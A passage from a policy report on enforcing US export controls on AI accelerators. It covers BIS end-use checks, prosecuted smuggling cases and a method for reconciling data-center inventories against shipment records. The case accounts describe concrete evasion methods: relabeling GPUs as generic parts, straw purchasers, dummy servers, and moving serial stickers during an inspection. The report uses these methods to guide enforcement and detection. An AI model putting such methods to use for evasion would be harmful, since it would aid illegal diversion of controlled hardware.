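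BIS has often failed to take even the first step. In the Russia audit, the inspector general reviewed 94 unverified checks from fiscal 2022 and 2023. BIS had not added 15 of the companies to any Watch List, and it added another 19 only after the auditors asked. One addition came 706 days after the check closed. Only eight of the 94 checks led BIS to put a company on the Unverified List. In one case, a company that was supposed to be in Hong Kong had no premises there and didn't answer requests for a visit. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody nominated it, and supervisors blamed staff turnover. Seven of the 38 unfavorable checks had no investigative lead.

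A shell company that buys accelerators in Southeast Asia could be in the same position. If it never answers the officer and BIS never lists it, the next seller to screen its name will find nothing.

### Results and staffing

The Russia audit also provides the best recent breakdown of ratings.

| Fiscal year | Favorable | Unfavorable | Unverified | Share not favorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 | 2 | 29 | 18% |
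| 2023 | 401 | 36 | 65 | 20% |
| Both | 544 | 38 | 94 | 20% |

BIS cites the 20% as proof that the checks work, but the figure can't be used to estimate how much is diverted overall because BIS chooses companies that look risky. Officers failed to complete a check (an "unverified" result) more than twice as often as they found signs of a violation (an "unfavorable" result).

The annual report for fiscal 2025 gives no ratings, so there is no equally recent figure for all of BIS's checks. Congress may be getting more detail, because a 2025 law requires BIS to report to congressional committees on end-use checks every year, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025). The State Department's Blue Lantern program is similar but covers commercial arms exports. Just under a third of the cases it closed in fiscal 2025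 were unfavorable, according to *Defense export checks find compliance improvements*, but the two programs choose their targets and grade their results differently.

A small number of people do most of this work. BIS's page on the program lists eleven officer positions, with two each in Beijing and Frankfurt and one each in Hong Kong, Taipei, Singapore, New Delhi, Dubai, Istanbul and Helsinki, as well as an analyst in Ottawa. This list is probably out of date. In June 2025, BIS's head wanted to increase the number of officers abroad from 12 to 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee that by July 2026 it had 25 enforcement officials overseas and was asking for 65 (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). He also said that BIS's enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle.

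Export control officers carried out about 88% of the checks in fiscal 2025, or roughly 1,620. The 12 officers averaged 135 checks each, or more than one every two working days, and also had to travel and write reports. An officer who spent one minute on each of 10,000 accelerators at a site would need 167 hours, or about four working weeks. At the current pace, an officer can look at a few racks and ask some questions, but can't do a full count.

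More money would help, though BIS has tended to get less than it asks for. Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, told Congress that the president's 2026 budget had sought a 123% increase for the enforcement division. The division's funding rose about 40%, from $87 million to $122 million. The request for 2027 is $301 million. BIS would also have to hire and keep staff. GAO, the congressional audit agency, found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan, and TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports staff turnover of nearly 20%.

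### Southeast Asia and the Gulf

The published totals don't show how many checks took place at data centers. The best-documented one was at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of NVIDIA chips. According to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), BIS noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025, investigators asked NVIDIA for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement carried out an on-site end-use check and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, which was still open in November 2026.

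This check went well beyond a routine visit. The agents had asked for the seller's records beforehand, and local police came with them, which probably made it harder for the company to turn them away. But the check came at least five months after the investigation began, and the two departments did not disclose what the agents counted or whether they compared serial numbers.

BIS could not give every large site in the region this much attention. Its program page lists one officer in Singapore, whose office handles information on Singapore, Malaysia and Australia. The page lists Brazil among the countries that no officer covers. BIS may have added posts since then, but the November rule has also given it more license applications to check in these places.

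US policy toward the United Arab Emirates has moved in the other direction. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that the July rule lets three groups receive advanced chips without a license: UAE government agencies, two local AI companies, and subsidiaries of certain large American cloud companies. The two local companies lose this status in April 2027 unless they "become US companies", a phrase BIS did not define. Without license applications, BIS can't do pre-license checks, so it depends more on visits after delivery. It can still make these visits because the chips remain subject to US export rules and the approval doesn't permit diversion. Some UAE companies had already developed security and anti-diversion measures under earlier authorizations, which could give an officer more to inspect than at an ordinary data center.

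### What sellers check for themselves

Sellers can check more customers than BIS can, and they often know more about the hardware. Most of their evidence is paperwork, such as the signed assurances and site details that BIS recommends collecting. BIS's *Things to Look for in Export Transactions* also warns sellers about buyers who are reluctant to explain what the goods are for, or whose business doesn't fit the order. These checks can expose a careless front company, but they may miss one that rents a real data center and supplies accurate documents about it.

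Some sellers also visit their customers to check on the goods. They have no legal power to enter a customer's building, but they can include a right of inspection in the contract and stop supplying a customer that refuses. According to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026), NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that the company had stopped selling to Megaspeed after it seemed unwilling to let NVIDIA's staff inspect some boxed equipment at a data center.

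It is sensible to ask about boxes because software can't identify their contents, and a sealed box could hold a working module, a broken one or nothing. A customer might refuse to show what is inside because another company owns the boxes, so a refusal doesn't prove smuggling. Still, NVIDIA could reasonably decline to ship more hardware to a customer that wouldn't let NVIDIA see the hardware it already had.

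NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to the joint statement. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Bloomberg's finding that shipments continued after the cut-off. A chip designer can refuse its own sales, but server makers and distributors also hold stock, and they may not know about the refusal or may not feel bound by it. To make a ban effective, NVIDIA would need to give these companies the customer's name and then check which serial numbers they had shipped to that customer.

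Sellers also have mixed motives, because refusing a sale loses them revenue and discovering a violation can create legal duties under General Prohibition Ten. Personal ties can worsen this conflict. At the same hearing, senators questioned Jensen Huang about an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He has acknowledged that some NVIDIA chips ended up in China but says the company didn't know (Gioino, 2026, *'Troubling and potentially telling'*). One Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to NVIDIA, which would help establish what the company had been told. Dated notes of each site visit, listing the serial numbers staff saw and the boxes they couldn't open, would also help show what it knew.

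### Golden Sentry: counting weapons by serial number

The Defense Department already tracks some exports one by one. Its Golden Sentry program monitors weapons that the US government sells or gives to other governments. Most receive only routine attention, but sensitive items such as Javelin and Stinger missiles and night-vision devices require "enhanced" monitoring. For these items, US embassy staff record each serial number in a central database, count the items within 90 days of delivery and every year after that, and inspect the security of the storage sites. The recipient government agrees to these checks as a condition of the transfer and must report losses.

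The war in Ukraine severely strained the system. In January 2024, the Defense Department's inspector general reported that serial-number inventories were overdue for $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion in enhanced-monitoring equipment sent to Ukraine, or 59% by value, as of June 2, 2023. The embassy had too few staff, and they couldn't travel freely in a war zone. The department had no procedures for monitoring in a hostile environment until December 2022, and its database had weak controls on accuracy. The department let Ukrainian forces use handheld scanners to take inventory where Americans couldn't go. The overdue share had already fallen substantially by June 2023.

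Weapons with overdue inventories aren't necessarily missing, and the inspector general did not examine whether anyone had diverted them. Calculating the 59% required a recorded serial number for each item and a date by which someone had to count it. BIS couldn't produce a similar figure for accelerators in Malaysia because it has no list of the units that should be there and no deadline for counting them.

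Those two features would be the most useful to copy. BIS could require a list of serial numbers and a yearly count as license conditions, and publish the share of counts that were late. An operator could also agree to inspections before receiving the hardware, as governments do under Golden Sentry. That agreement would be weaker, however, because governments that receive missiles expect to need American weapons for decades, while a rack may go to a private company that can sell it, lease it or go bankrupt.

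Self-inventory is riskier for accelerators than it was for missiles in Ukraine. Ukrainian soldiers urgently needed the missiles, whereas a data center operator under suspicion may have sold the modules whose labels it is supposed to scan. Attestation, which isn't possible with missiles, offers some protection, but not for boxed or broken units.

Accelerators are in some ways easier to monitor than the weapons tracked under Golden Sentry. They aren't used up like missiles, most stay in the same building for years, and inspectors can reach them without entering a war zone. But a single site holds far more of them, and repairs constantly change the inventory. If a site replaced 200 modules a year, a yearly count would show 200 discrepancies unless the operator reported each replacement when it happened. A similar program for accelerators would therefore need regular repair records as well as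 inspectors.

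## How have accelerators been diverted despite the paperwork?

Repair records would not have helped much in most of the known smuggling cases, because the accelerators left for China before anyone installed them. The usual paperwork existed, and much of it looked correct. Typically, someone lied in one document, and nobody compared it with a second document that would have exposed the lie.

Most of the public detail comes from prosecutors, so it matters how far each case has gone. An indictment or criminal complaint is only an accusation. A defendant who pleads guilty admits the crimes charged, but not necessarily every detail in the prosecutors' account. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five US prosecutions. So far, these have led to some guilty pleas and judgments, and to one decision excluding key evidence.

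### Dummy servers in a warehouse

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people with ties to Super Micro, a California server maker: Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, they arranged for an unnamed company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. The servers, many of them built in the United States, went through Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan to the buyer. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

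The buyer purchased about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At $350,000 per server, roughly the resale price of eight B200s, that would be nearly 1,500 servers with close to 12,000 accelerators.

The main false record was the claim that the buyer was the end user. Prosecutors say the defendants and the buyer's executives forged documents to support it so that Super Micro's staff would approve the orders. The logistics company's waybills to China and the lack of installation records should have contradicted the claim. At the same assumed price, $2.5 billion would buy about 7,000 servers, and a company that had installed that many would have test results, rack positions and a very large electricity bill.

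In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team recorded a count of 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes, but prosecutors allege that the machines in the warehouse were dummies, or non-working replicas. KEYT, a California news outlet, reports that Sun allegedly took photos and videos of the dummies for an auditor who was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment paid for by the buyer.

Some of the same dummies allegedly reappeared when the Commerce Department came to inspect. On December 18, 2025, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes. Prosecutors say Sun answered questions during the inspection while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

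An officer with a complete list of serial numbers could have compared it with every sticker and found nothing wrong. But a dummy can't report the serial numbers of its GPUs or run attestation, so trying to switch on a few of the servers would probably have ended the scheme. The Justice Department's announcement describes the camera footage and messages about quantities, destinations in China and how to hide the scheme, but not what first made investigators suspicious.

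Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). EconoTimes gives November 12 as the date of the plea agreement, which requires Sun to testify if prosecutors ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang is still at large. Super Micro is not a defendant, as it noted in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), and it has cut ties with all three.

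### New labels in Operation Gatekeeper

In another case, smugglers used shipping papers that misdescribed both the goods and the recipients. The Justice Department announced the results of the investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, in December 2025 in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for them.

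The charges against two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, were still allegations at the time of the announcement. Prosecutors say their associates used straw purchasers, who pose as the real customer while buying for someone else. These buyers claimed the GPUs were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no license. At several US warehouses, Gong's workers allegedly replaced NVIDIA's labels with labels for SANDKYAN, a company that didn't exist. The export papers then described the GPUs as generic computer parts.

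That description would also have kept the shipments out of a search for ".z" classifications in export filings. Officials would have had to find these filings among thousands of similar ones for ordinary computer parts before they could check the shipments.

Several other records could have exposed the false description. The original seller's invoice would show NVIDIA GPUs going to the same warehouse shortly before the "generic parts" left it. Bank records would show payments from China for goods supposedly meant for American customers. Replacing the label also wouldn't change the serial number stored on the board, which anyone who installed the GPU in a server could have read.

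Federal authorities detained some of the equipment, and Yuan allegedly directed discussions about a story that would get it released. In all, the government seized more than $50 million in NVIDIA hardware and cash.

### False customers and false destinations

In most of the other US cases, the defendants allegedly used a simpler lie to avoid the license requirement, naming a false customer or destination.

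The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* covers four people charged in Florida in November 2025. Prosecutors allege that a Tampa company, Janford Realtor, posed as the customer for GPUs that were going to China. Despite its name, the company had never completed a real estate deal, according to EconoTimes. The indictment describes two completed exports, totaling 400 A100s, and two more that law enforcement stopped. The seller's customer file could have looked complete, with a real company and address. Property records, or a question about where a real estate firm planned to run the GPUs, would have raised doubts.

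In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang over exports of H100s and other GPUs by their company, ALX Solutions. The shipping papers named freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but the payments came from Hong Kong and mainland China. According to the complaint, a US export control officer in Singapore made an end-use inquiry about one purchase but could not confirm that it had arrived, and the supposed customer did not exist at the address on the invoice.

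Prosecutors have brought similar charges in 2026. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged plan by Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company and send them to China through Thailand. In October, federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company over an alleged scheme involving more than $300 million worth of servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. Prosecutors say the servers went through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork, according to Uko (2026) in *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

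US customs officers had little reason to stop shipments like these. According to EconoTimes, the paperwork in one Los Angeles case looked valid when the goods left because exports to Malaysia and Singapore didn't require licenses at the time. The best evidence against the declared destination was abroad, in local import records, onward waybills and the warehouse. The November 2026 license requirement for both countries may help, but a false customer can also apply for a license.

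### Charges in Singapore and Taiwan

In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud rather than smuggling, accusing them of lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. Singapore doesn't enforce every US export rule, but deceiving a supplier is a crime under its own law. The home affairs minister said the case involved $390 million in transactions and the servers had gone on to Malaysia, but he didn't know whether that was their final destination. The allegedly false records were the statements to suppliers, and the obvious check on them was Malaysian import and export records. The investigation began with an anonymous tip rather than a routine comparison of records.

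In November 2026, Singapore charged another executive, a Chinese national, over purchases of 917 servers that may contain NVIDIA accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. At eight per server, that would be 7,336 accelerators. The server maker's build records should show whether they were installed.

In August, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 B300 servers (57%) had entered China, EconoTimes reports. If the other 56 went to the declared customer, an inspector who visited could have seen a room full of genuine servers and noticed nothing wrong. Only a comparison with the full list of 130 would have shown that most were missing.

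### A rack that serial numbers traced to Malaysia

Investigators uncovered most of these cases through tips, seizures, payments or site visits, but in November 2026 journalists used serial numbers to trace an apparent diversion. Bloomberg found documents in China that listed serial numbers for a GB300 rack and traced the rack to the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte, according to *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026). The documents placed the rack, which has 72 Blackwell GPUs, at a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive.

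Gigabyte then checked its own sales and found that the serial numbers matched a server it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). Gigabyte didn't name the customer and said it did not know how the server had reached China. The company requires customers to promise in writing that they won't divert servers, so that promise may have been the false record. But the customer could also have resold the server to someone who broke the promise, and the matching serial numbers don't show which happened.

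Loans had created other useful records. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that companies linked to Alice Huang used AI equipment worth up to $270 million to secure loans, according to Chinese central bank records. Much of the equipment was registered at the same Shanghai data center. Loan records can reveal hardware that a smuggler would hide from export officials, because borrowers want lenders to know exactly what they own.

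The match only connects two sets of documents, and a dishonest borrower could list serial numbers for hardware it doesn't have. That seems less likely here, since the numbers matched a real sale of the right kind of machine, but inspecting the rack would provide stronger evidence. The match also came roughly a year after the sale. Gigabyte said that US officials had not contacted it and that it believed it had since sent smaller shipments to the same customer. Regularly comparing such documents might have led the company to stop those shipments.

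Chinese purchasing records are another source of evidence from outside the seller's chain. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit networks through public records, found at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips, worth $1.7 million, in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutions between July 2025 and January 2026. Many were part of much larger contracts, and C4ADS (2026) describes the suppliers as "uncredentialed companies". One contract in C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) is for four A100s for a state research institute. A100s were legal to export to China until the 2022 controls, so a contract for old models isn't proof of smuggling. The chips' serial numbers would show when NVIDIA made them and who first bought them.

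### The dispute over Megaspeed

The Megaspeed case involves far more hardware, but the criminal investigation was still open in November 2026, and much of the public evidence is circumstantial. Megaspeed has reportedly acquired $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion of NVIDIA hardware since 2023, including more than 136,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026).

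The strongest early warning came when Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported more hardware than its declared data center capacity seemed to justify, as Tom's Hardware reported in December 2025. Capacity is a useful check because this much hardware needs a lot of space and power. By a rough calculation, all 136,000 GPUs would fill about 1,900 racks and draw up to 270 megawatts if they were in GB300 racks. Older models would need less power, but still enough for one very large data center or several smaller ones. A shortage of capacity doesn't prove diversion, because the hardware could be in storage or in a building that another company owns.

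The shipments Bloomberg found from after NVIDIA's cut-off were worth $787 million, according to Stanciuc, or about a sixth of Megaspeed's reported total. The import records don't show where the hardware went after it arrived.

In late November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. It did not state in the rule that a diversion had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). The government needs much less evidence for a listing than for a conviction.

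Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable US and local laws, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). It also says Alice Huang left in August 2025. Tom's Hardware reported in November that the company had announced an inventory audit to account for all its restricted GPUs, while Malaysia was investigating whether a subsidiary had exported hardware after importing it. The audit could clear up much of the dispute if it lists every unit by serial number and an outsider can check the list.

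NVIDIA also denies wrongdoing. At the December hearing, Jensen Huang testified that he first learned in 2025 that Megaspeed might be diverting chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

### Repair shops in China

Some of the best evidence of smuggling comes from repair companies. In July 2025, Reuters reported that about a dozen small companies in China specialized in repairing NVIDIA's restricted accelerators, mainly H100s and A100s. One company in Shenzhen said it could repair up to 500 a month. Its test room had space for 256 servers and recreated the conditions in its customers' data centers.

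The A100s could have arrived before the export controls, but the United States restricted exports of the H100 to China before NVIDIA began selling it. An H100 in a Shenzhen workshop had therefore almost certainly left the authorized supply chain, and a seller's records probably still list it in another country.

The owners use these shops because repair through NVIDIA would expose them. An independent repair leaves no entry in NVIDIA's return file, so the supplier's records show a server in Malaysia that has never failed. That isn't suspicious for one server, but if a site with 10,000 accelerators never requests a replacement, the supplier should find out why.

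Repair volumes can also give a crude estimate of how many accelerators are in use. A shop that repaired 500 a month would handle 6,000 a year, which implies 300,000 accelerators in use if 2% needed repair each year, or 100,000 if 6% did. The real number could be below even 100,000, because 500 was the shop's stated maximum, some of the A100s were legal imports, and smuggled hardware may fail more often after rough handling. The calculation suggests a large market but doesn't give a reliable total.

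### How many accelerators have smugglers moved?

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled accelerators. The best-known estimate is from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report puts the number of AI chips smuggled to China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. It draws on reports of individual smuggling operations and other market evidence, and the range is wide because much smuggling goes unreported.

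The Financial Times (2025) used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion worth of NVIDIA's processors reached China in three months of that year. At the resale price of a B200, that would be about 23,000 accelerators, or more than 90,000 a year if the pace continued. But those three months came after the US tightened its controls, so they may not have been typical.

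C4ADS took a much narrower approach, searching trade records for individual shipments. It identified 50 shipments of restricted GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or an average of $268,000 each, roughly the price of one server with eight GPUs. The count probably captures a small part of the trade, because this kind of search depends on accurate descriptions of the goods and would miss GPUs declared as "generic computer parts".

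Court cases provide another minimum. The $510 million in the Super Micro indictment, the $160 million in Hsu's case and the $300 million in the October arrest total $970 million, which would buy about 22,000 accelerators at the B200 price or 38,000 at the H100 price. If everything the Super Micro buyer purchased went to China, the total would rise to $2.96 billion, or 67,000 to 114,000 accelerators. These counts don't subtract the cost of the other parts in each server, and most of the claims behind them are still allegations. Even so, they make the lower end of CNAS's range look too low, at least for more recent years.

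| Source | Method | Result | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Reported operations and market evidence | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips in 2024 | How much smuggling goes unreported |
| Financial Times | Contracts, filings and interviews | At least $1 billion in three months of 2025 | That sellers delivered what the documents describe |
| C4ADS | Trade records | 50 shipments worth $13.4 million, 2023–2025 | That smugglers describe the goods accurately |
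| Three US cases | Sum of prosecutors' figures | $970 million | That the allegations are correct |

NVIDIA long disputed that the problem was serious. In May 2025, Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of diversion and pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, so nobody could carry one off in a backpack. NVIDIA also argued that building a data center from smuggled parts without official support makes no technical or economic sense. Racks are harder to smuggle than single cards, but the Shanghai records suggest that weight alone doesn't stop smugglers. Smuggled hardware probably also costs more to run, but the repair shops had found customers who were willing to do without NVIDIA's support.

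NVIDIA's position has since changed. Huang told senators in December 2026 that he now believes people are smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips. He still says NVIDIA complied with export controls and is strengthening its safeguards, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He blamed a complicated supply chain, which is a fair explanation of why NVIDIA may not know where a chip ends up but a less convincing reason not to find out, since NVIDIA's own support staff handle serial numbers every day.

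### Renting computing power

A Chinese company can also use restricted accelerators without moving any. It can rent computing time from a data center in Malaysia, send its programs over the internet and download the results. Every serial number will still match the seller's list, and an inspector who runs attestation on the whole site will find nothing wrong.

At the December hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (transcript in Hendrix). Ownership can make these arrangements hard to recognize. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. Leasing computing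 time may produce only a contract and monthly bills, without the shipping records that a sale should produce.

Remote rental can be legal, and much of it probably was before the November 2026 rule. Gigabyte tells its buyers not to rent computing power to Chinese-backed companies, but only contracts, payments and usage records would show whether the buyers comply.

Renting accelerators may be a substitute for buying smuggled ones. A company that can rent 1,000 accelerators in Malaysia has less reason to pay black-market prices for them in Shenzhen. If the new rule makes renting harder, demand for smuggled hardware could rise, and accurate inventories would matter more.

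### Where custody was lost

None of the prosecutions described here is known to involve hardware that someone removed from a working data center, diverted during a repair or took from a disposal bin. One reason is that new servers in factory boxes are easier to sell and move, and their disappearance doesn't interrupt any running service. But investigators also look mainly at sales and shipments, so they are more likely to find diversion there and might never learn of a theft through false repair returns.

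| Point where custody was lost | Cases | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before delivery to the declared customer or destination | Operation Gatekeeper; Florida and California cases; alleged Thailand plan | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty; the other accounts here rest on allegations |
| After delivery, before installation | Super Micro | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang at large |
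| After installation | None confirmed | – |
| At repair | None confirmed; Chinese repair shops service units that had already left the chain | Press reports |
| At disposal | None confirmed | – |
| Unknown | Singapore and Taiwan cases; Gigabyte rack | Charges in Singapore and Taiwan; Gigabyte confirmed the serial number match |
| Diversion not established | Megaspeed | On the Entity List; criminal investigation open in November; company denies wrongdoing |
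| Custody not lost | Remote rental | Legality depends on the customer, the amount of computing power and the date |

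## How could facility inventories be matched against shipment records?

The rack in Shanghai could be traced from a single serial number, which appeared in the documents for a 96 million yuan ($14 million) loan. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged the rack as security for the loan. According to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*, Bloomberg's reporters looked up the number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte had built the rack. News reports differ on how firmly Gigabyte had matched the rack to its own sales. AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026) reports that the company had traced the serial numbers to its shipments. Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026), published the same day, reports that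 it was still investigating whether the rack was the one it had shipped.

Checking a whole data center this way involves thousands of serial numbers, records from several companies and ongoing repairs. An investigator would collect the lists, put the identifiers into one format and link modules to servers. They would then build the *book inventory*, the units that should be on site according to the records, and compare it with the *physical inventory*, the units actually found there. Explaining every difference is the slow part. Accountants call the whole process reconciliation.

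### Collecting the lists

The investigator needs at least three lists. The chip maker's list should give each module's serial number, production date and buyer. The server builder's list should show which modules went into each server and who bought the server. The facility's list should cover everything installed, in storage or away for repair. If all three lists came from the facility, the comparison would only show that the facility's records agreed with each other.

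Records of old sales matter as much as records of new ones, because without them an investigator would have to accept the operator's word for its starting inventory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty under which several years of sales records would be collected from chip makers such as NVIDIA and Huawei and server builders such as Dell and Supermicro. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) predicts that a census using makers' records could achieve very high coverage fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies hold most of these chips. That seems right for the big cloud companies but is less convincing for the shell companies in the smuggling cases, which hold a few hundred servers for a few weeks. The paper also warns that governments could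 press companies to falsify their records.

NVIDIA now requires cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in AI computing to use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their GPUs are, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026). NVIDIA could compare those reports with its sales records, though the reports would omit boxed and broken GPUs.

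All the lists need the same cut-off time, such as midnight on June 30. Otherwise a server that arrives on Monday and gets its first scan on Tuesday will be on one list but not another. The companies may also object to showing each other their customers or stock, which is a reason to consider matching the records confidentially.

### Making the lists comparable

The same serial number can be written differently in inventory and shipment records. One clerk may keep the hyphens while another leaves them out, a spreadsheet may drop leading zeros, or someone may read a zero as the letter O. A program can fix most of these differences, but rules that are too aggressive cause new errors. Removing every leading zero, for example, may merge two genuine numbers into one. The program should keep the original text next to the cleaned version, and match on maker and model as well as serial number, since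 two makers could issue the same number.

Matching also requires care with units. The Chinese loan records that Reuters examined cover "up to 764 AI servers and modules", according to The Korea Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026). The total seems to combine 512 servers with 252 "modules" that another company pledged for a $70 million loan. The loan comes to about $278,000 per module, so the modules are very unlikely to be single GPUs. If each is a server with eight GPUs, a program that recorded them as 252 accelerators would undercount by 1,764.

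The next step is to link modules to servers. If a facility lists only its servers, the investigator can use the builder's records to look up the eight module numbers for each server's serial number, then update that list with every later repair in order. If the build records are missing, software can read the module numbers from servers that still work.

### The balance

The book inventory follows from a simple formula:

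book inventory = opening inventory + receipts − removals

Suppose a new data center opens with no accelerators and receives 16,384 modules in 2,048 servers. Over the next year, its records show these events.

| Event | Change | Book total |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered | +16,384 | 16,384 |
| Sent for repair | −400 | 15,984 |
| Replacements received | +380 | 16,364 |
| Moved to another site | −1,024 | 15,340 |
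| Destroyed | −96 | 15,244 |

The 20 modules still owed by the supplier are not alarming, because a site with this many repairs would normally have about 23 away.

A count then finds 15,180 modules, 64 fewer than the books show. Matching the serial numbers shows that 88 modules in the books are not on site. The difference in the totals is smaller because another 24 modules are on site but not in the books.

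To get this result, the investigator replaces each number in the formula with a list. For every serial number, the program finds the last recorded event before the cut-off and includes the module in the book inventory only if that event was an arrival. The order of events matters because a supplier sometimes repairs a module and sends the same one back. A program that removed every module that had ever left would wrongly exclude it.

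Call the set of modules in the books *B* and the set found on site *P*. Then *B* ∖ *P* is the set of missing modules, and *P* ∖ *B* is the set of unrecorded ones. The modules in both sets cancel out, so the difference between the totals is

|*B*| − |*P*| = |*B* ∖ *P*| − |*P* ∖ *B*|

15,244 − 15,180 = 88 − 24 = 64

The total therefore understated the number of missing modules by 24, because it included 24 unrecorded ones. It also did not show which modules were missing. In all, 112 modules need an explanation, not 64.

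Totals are also easy to manipulate. If the operator had bought another 64 dead modules of the right model and put them on a shelf, the count would have matched the books even though 88 of the original modules were still missing.

### Sorting the differences

Most differences have an ordinary cause, but a smuggler can imitate nearly all of them.

| Difference | Innocent cause | Suspicious cause | Useful evidence |
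|---|---|---|---|
| In transit | The truck is still on its way | The truck went somewhere else | Carrier's waybill, scan at the other end |
| Late entry | Staff haven't recorded a delivery or move | Staff made up an entry after the count | Date on the original document, edit history |
| Repair swap | The supplier sent a different module | Someone sold a healthy module as faulty | Supplier's return file |
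| Duplicate serial number | A typing error, or a number shared by two parts | A copied label | Number stored on the board, attestation |
| Same module claimed by two sites | A transfer that only one site recorded | Two sites using one module to cover for a missing one | Counts at both sites on the same day |

Records from outside the company deserve more weight. A waybill from March is good evidence that a module left in March, while a database entry that a technician made the day after seeing the list of missing modules is weak evidence, even if it is true. The "in transit" status also needs a time limit. After about 30 days, the investigator should treat the module as missing until someone produces a receipt.

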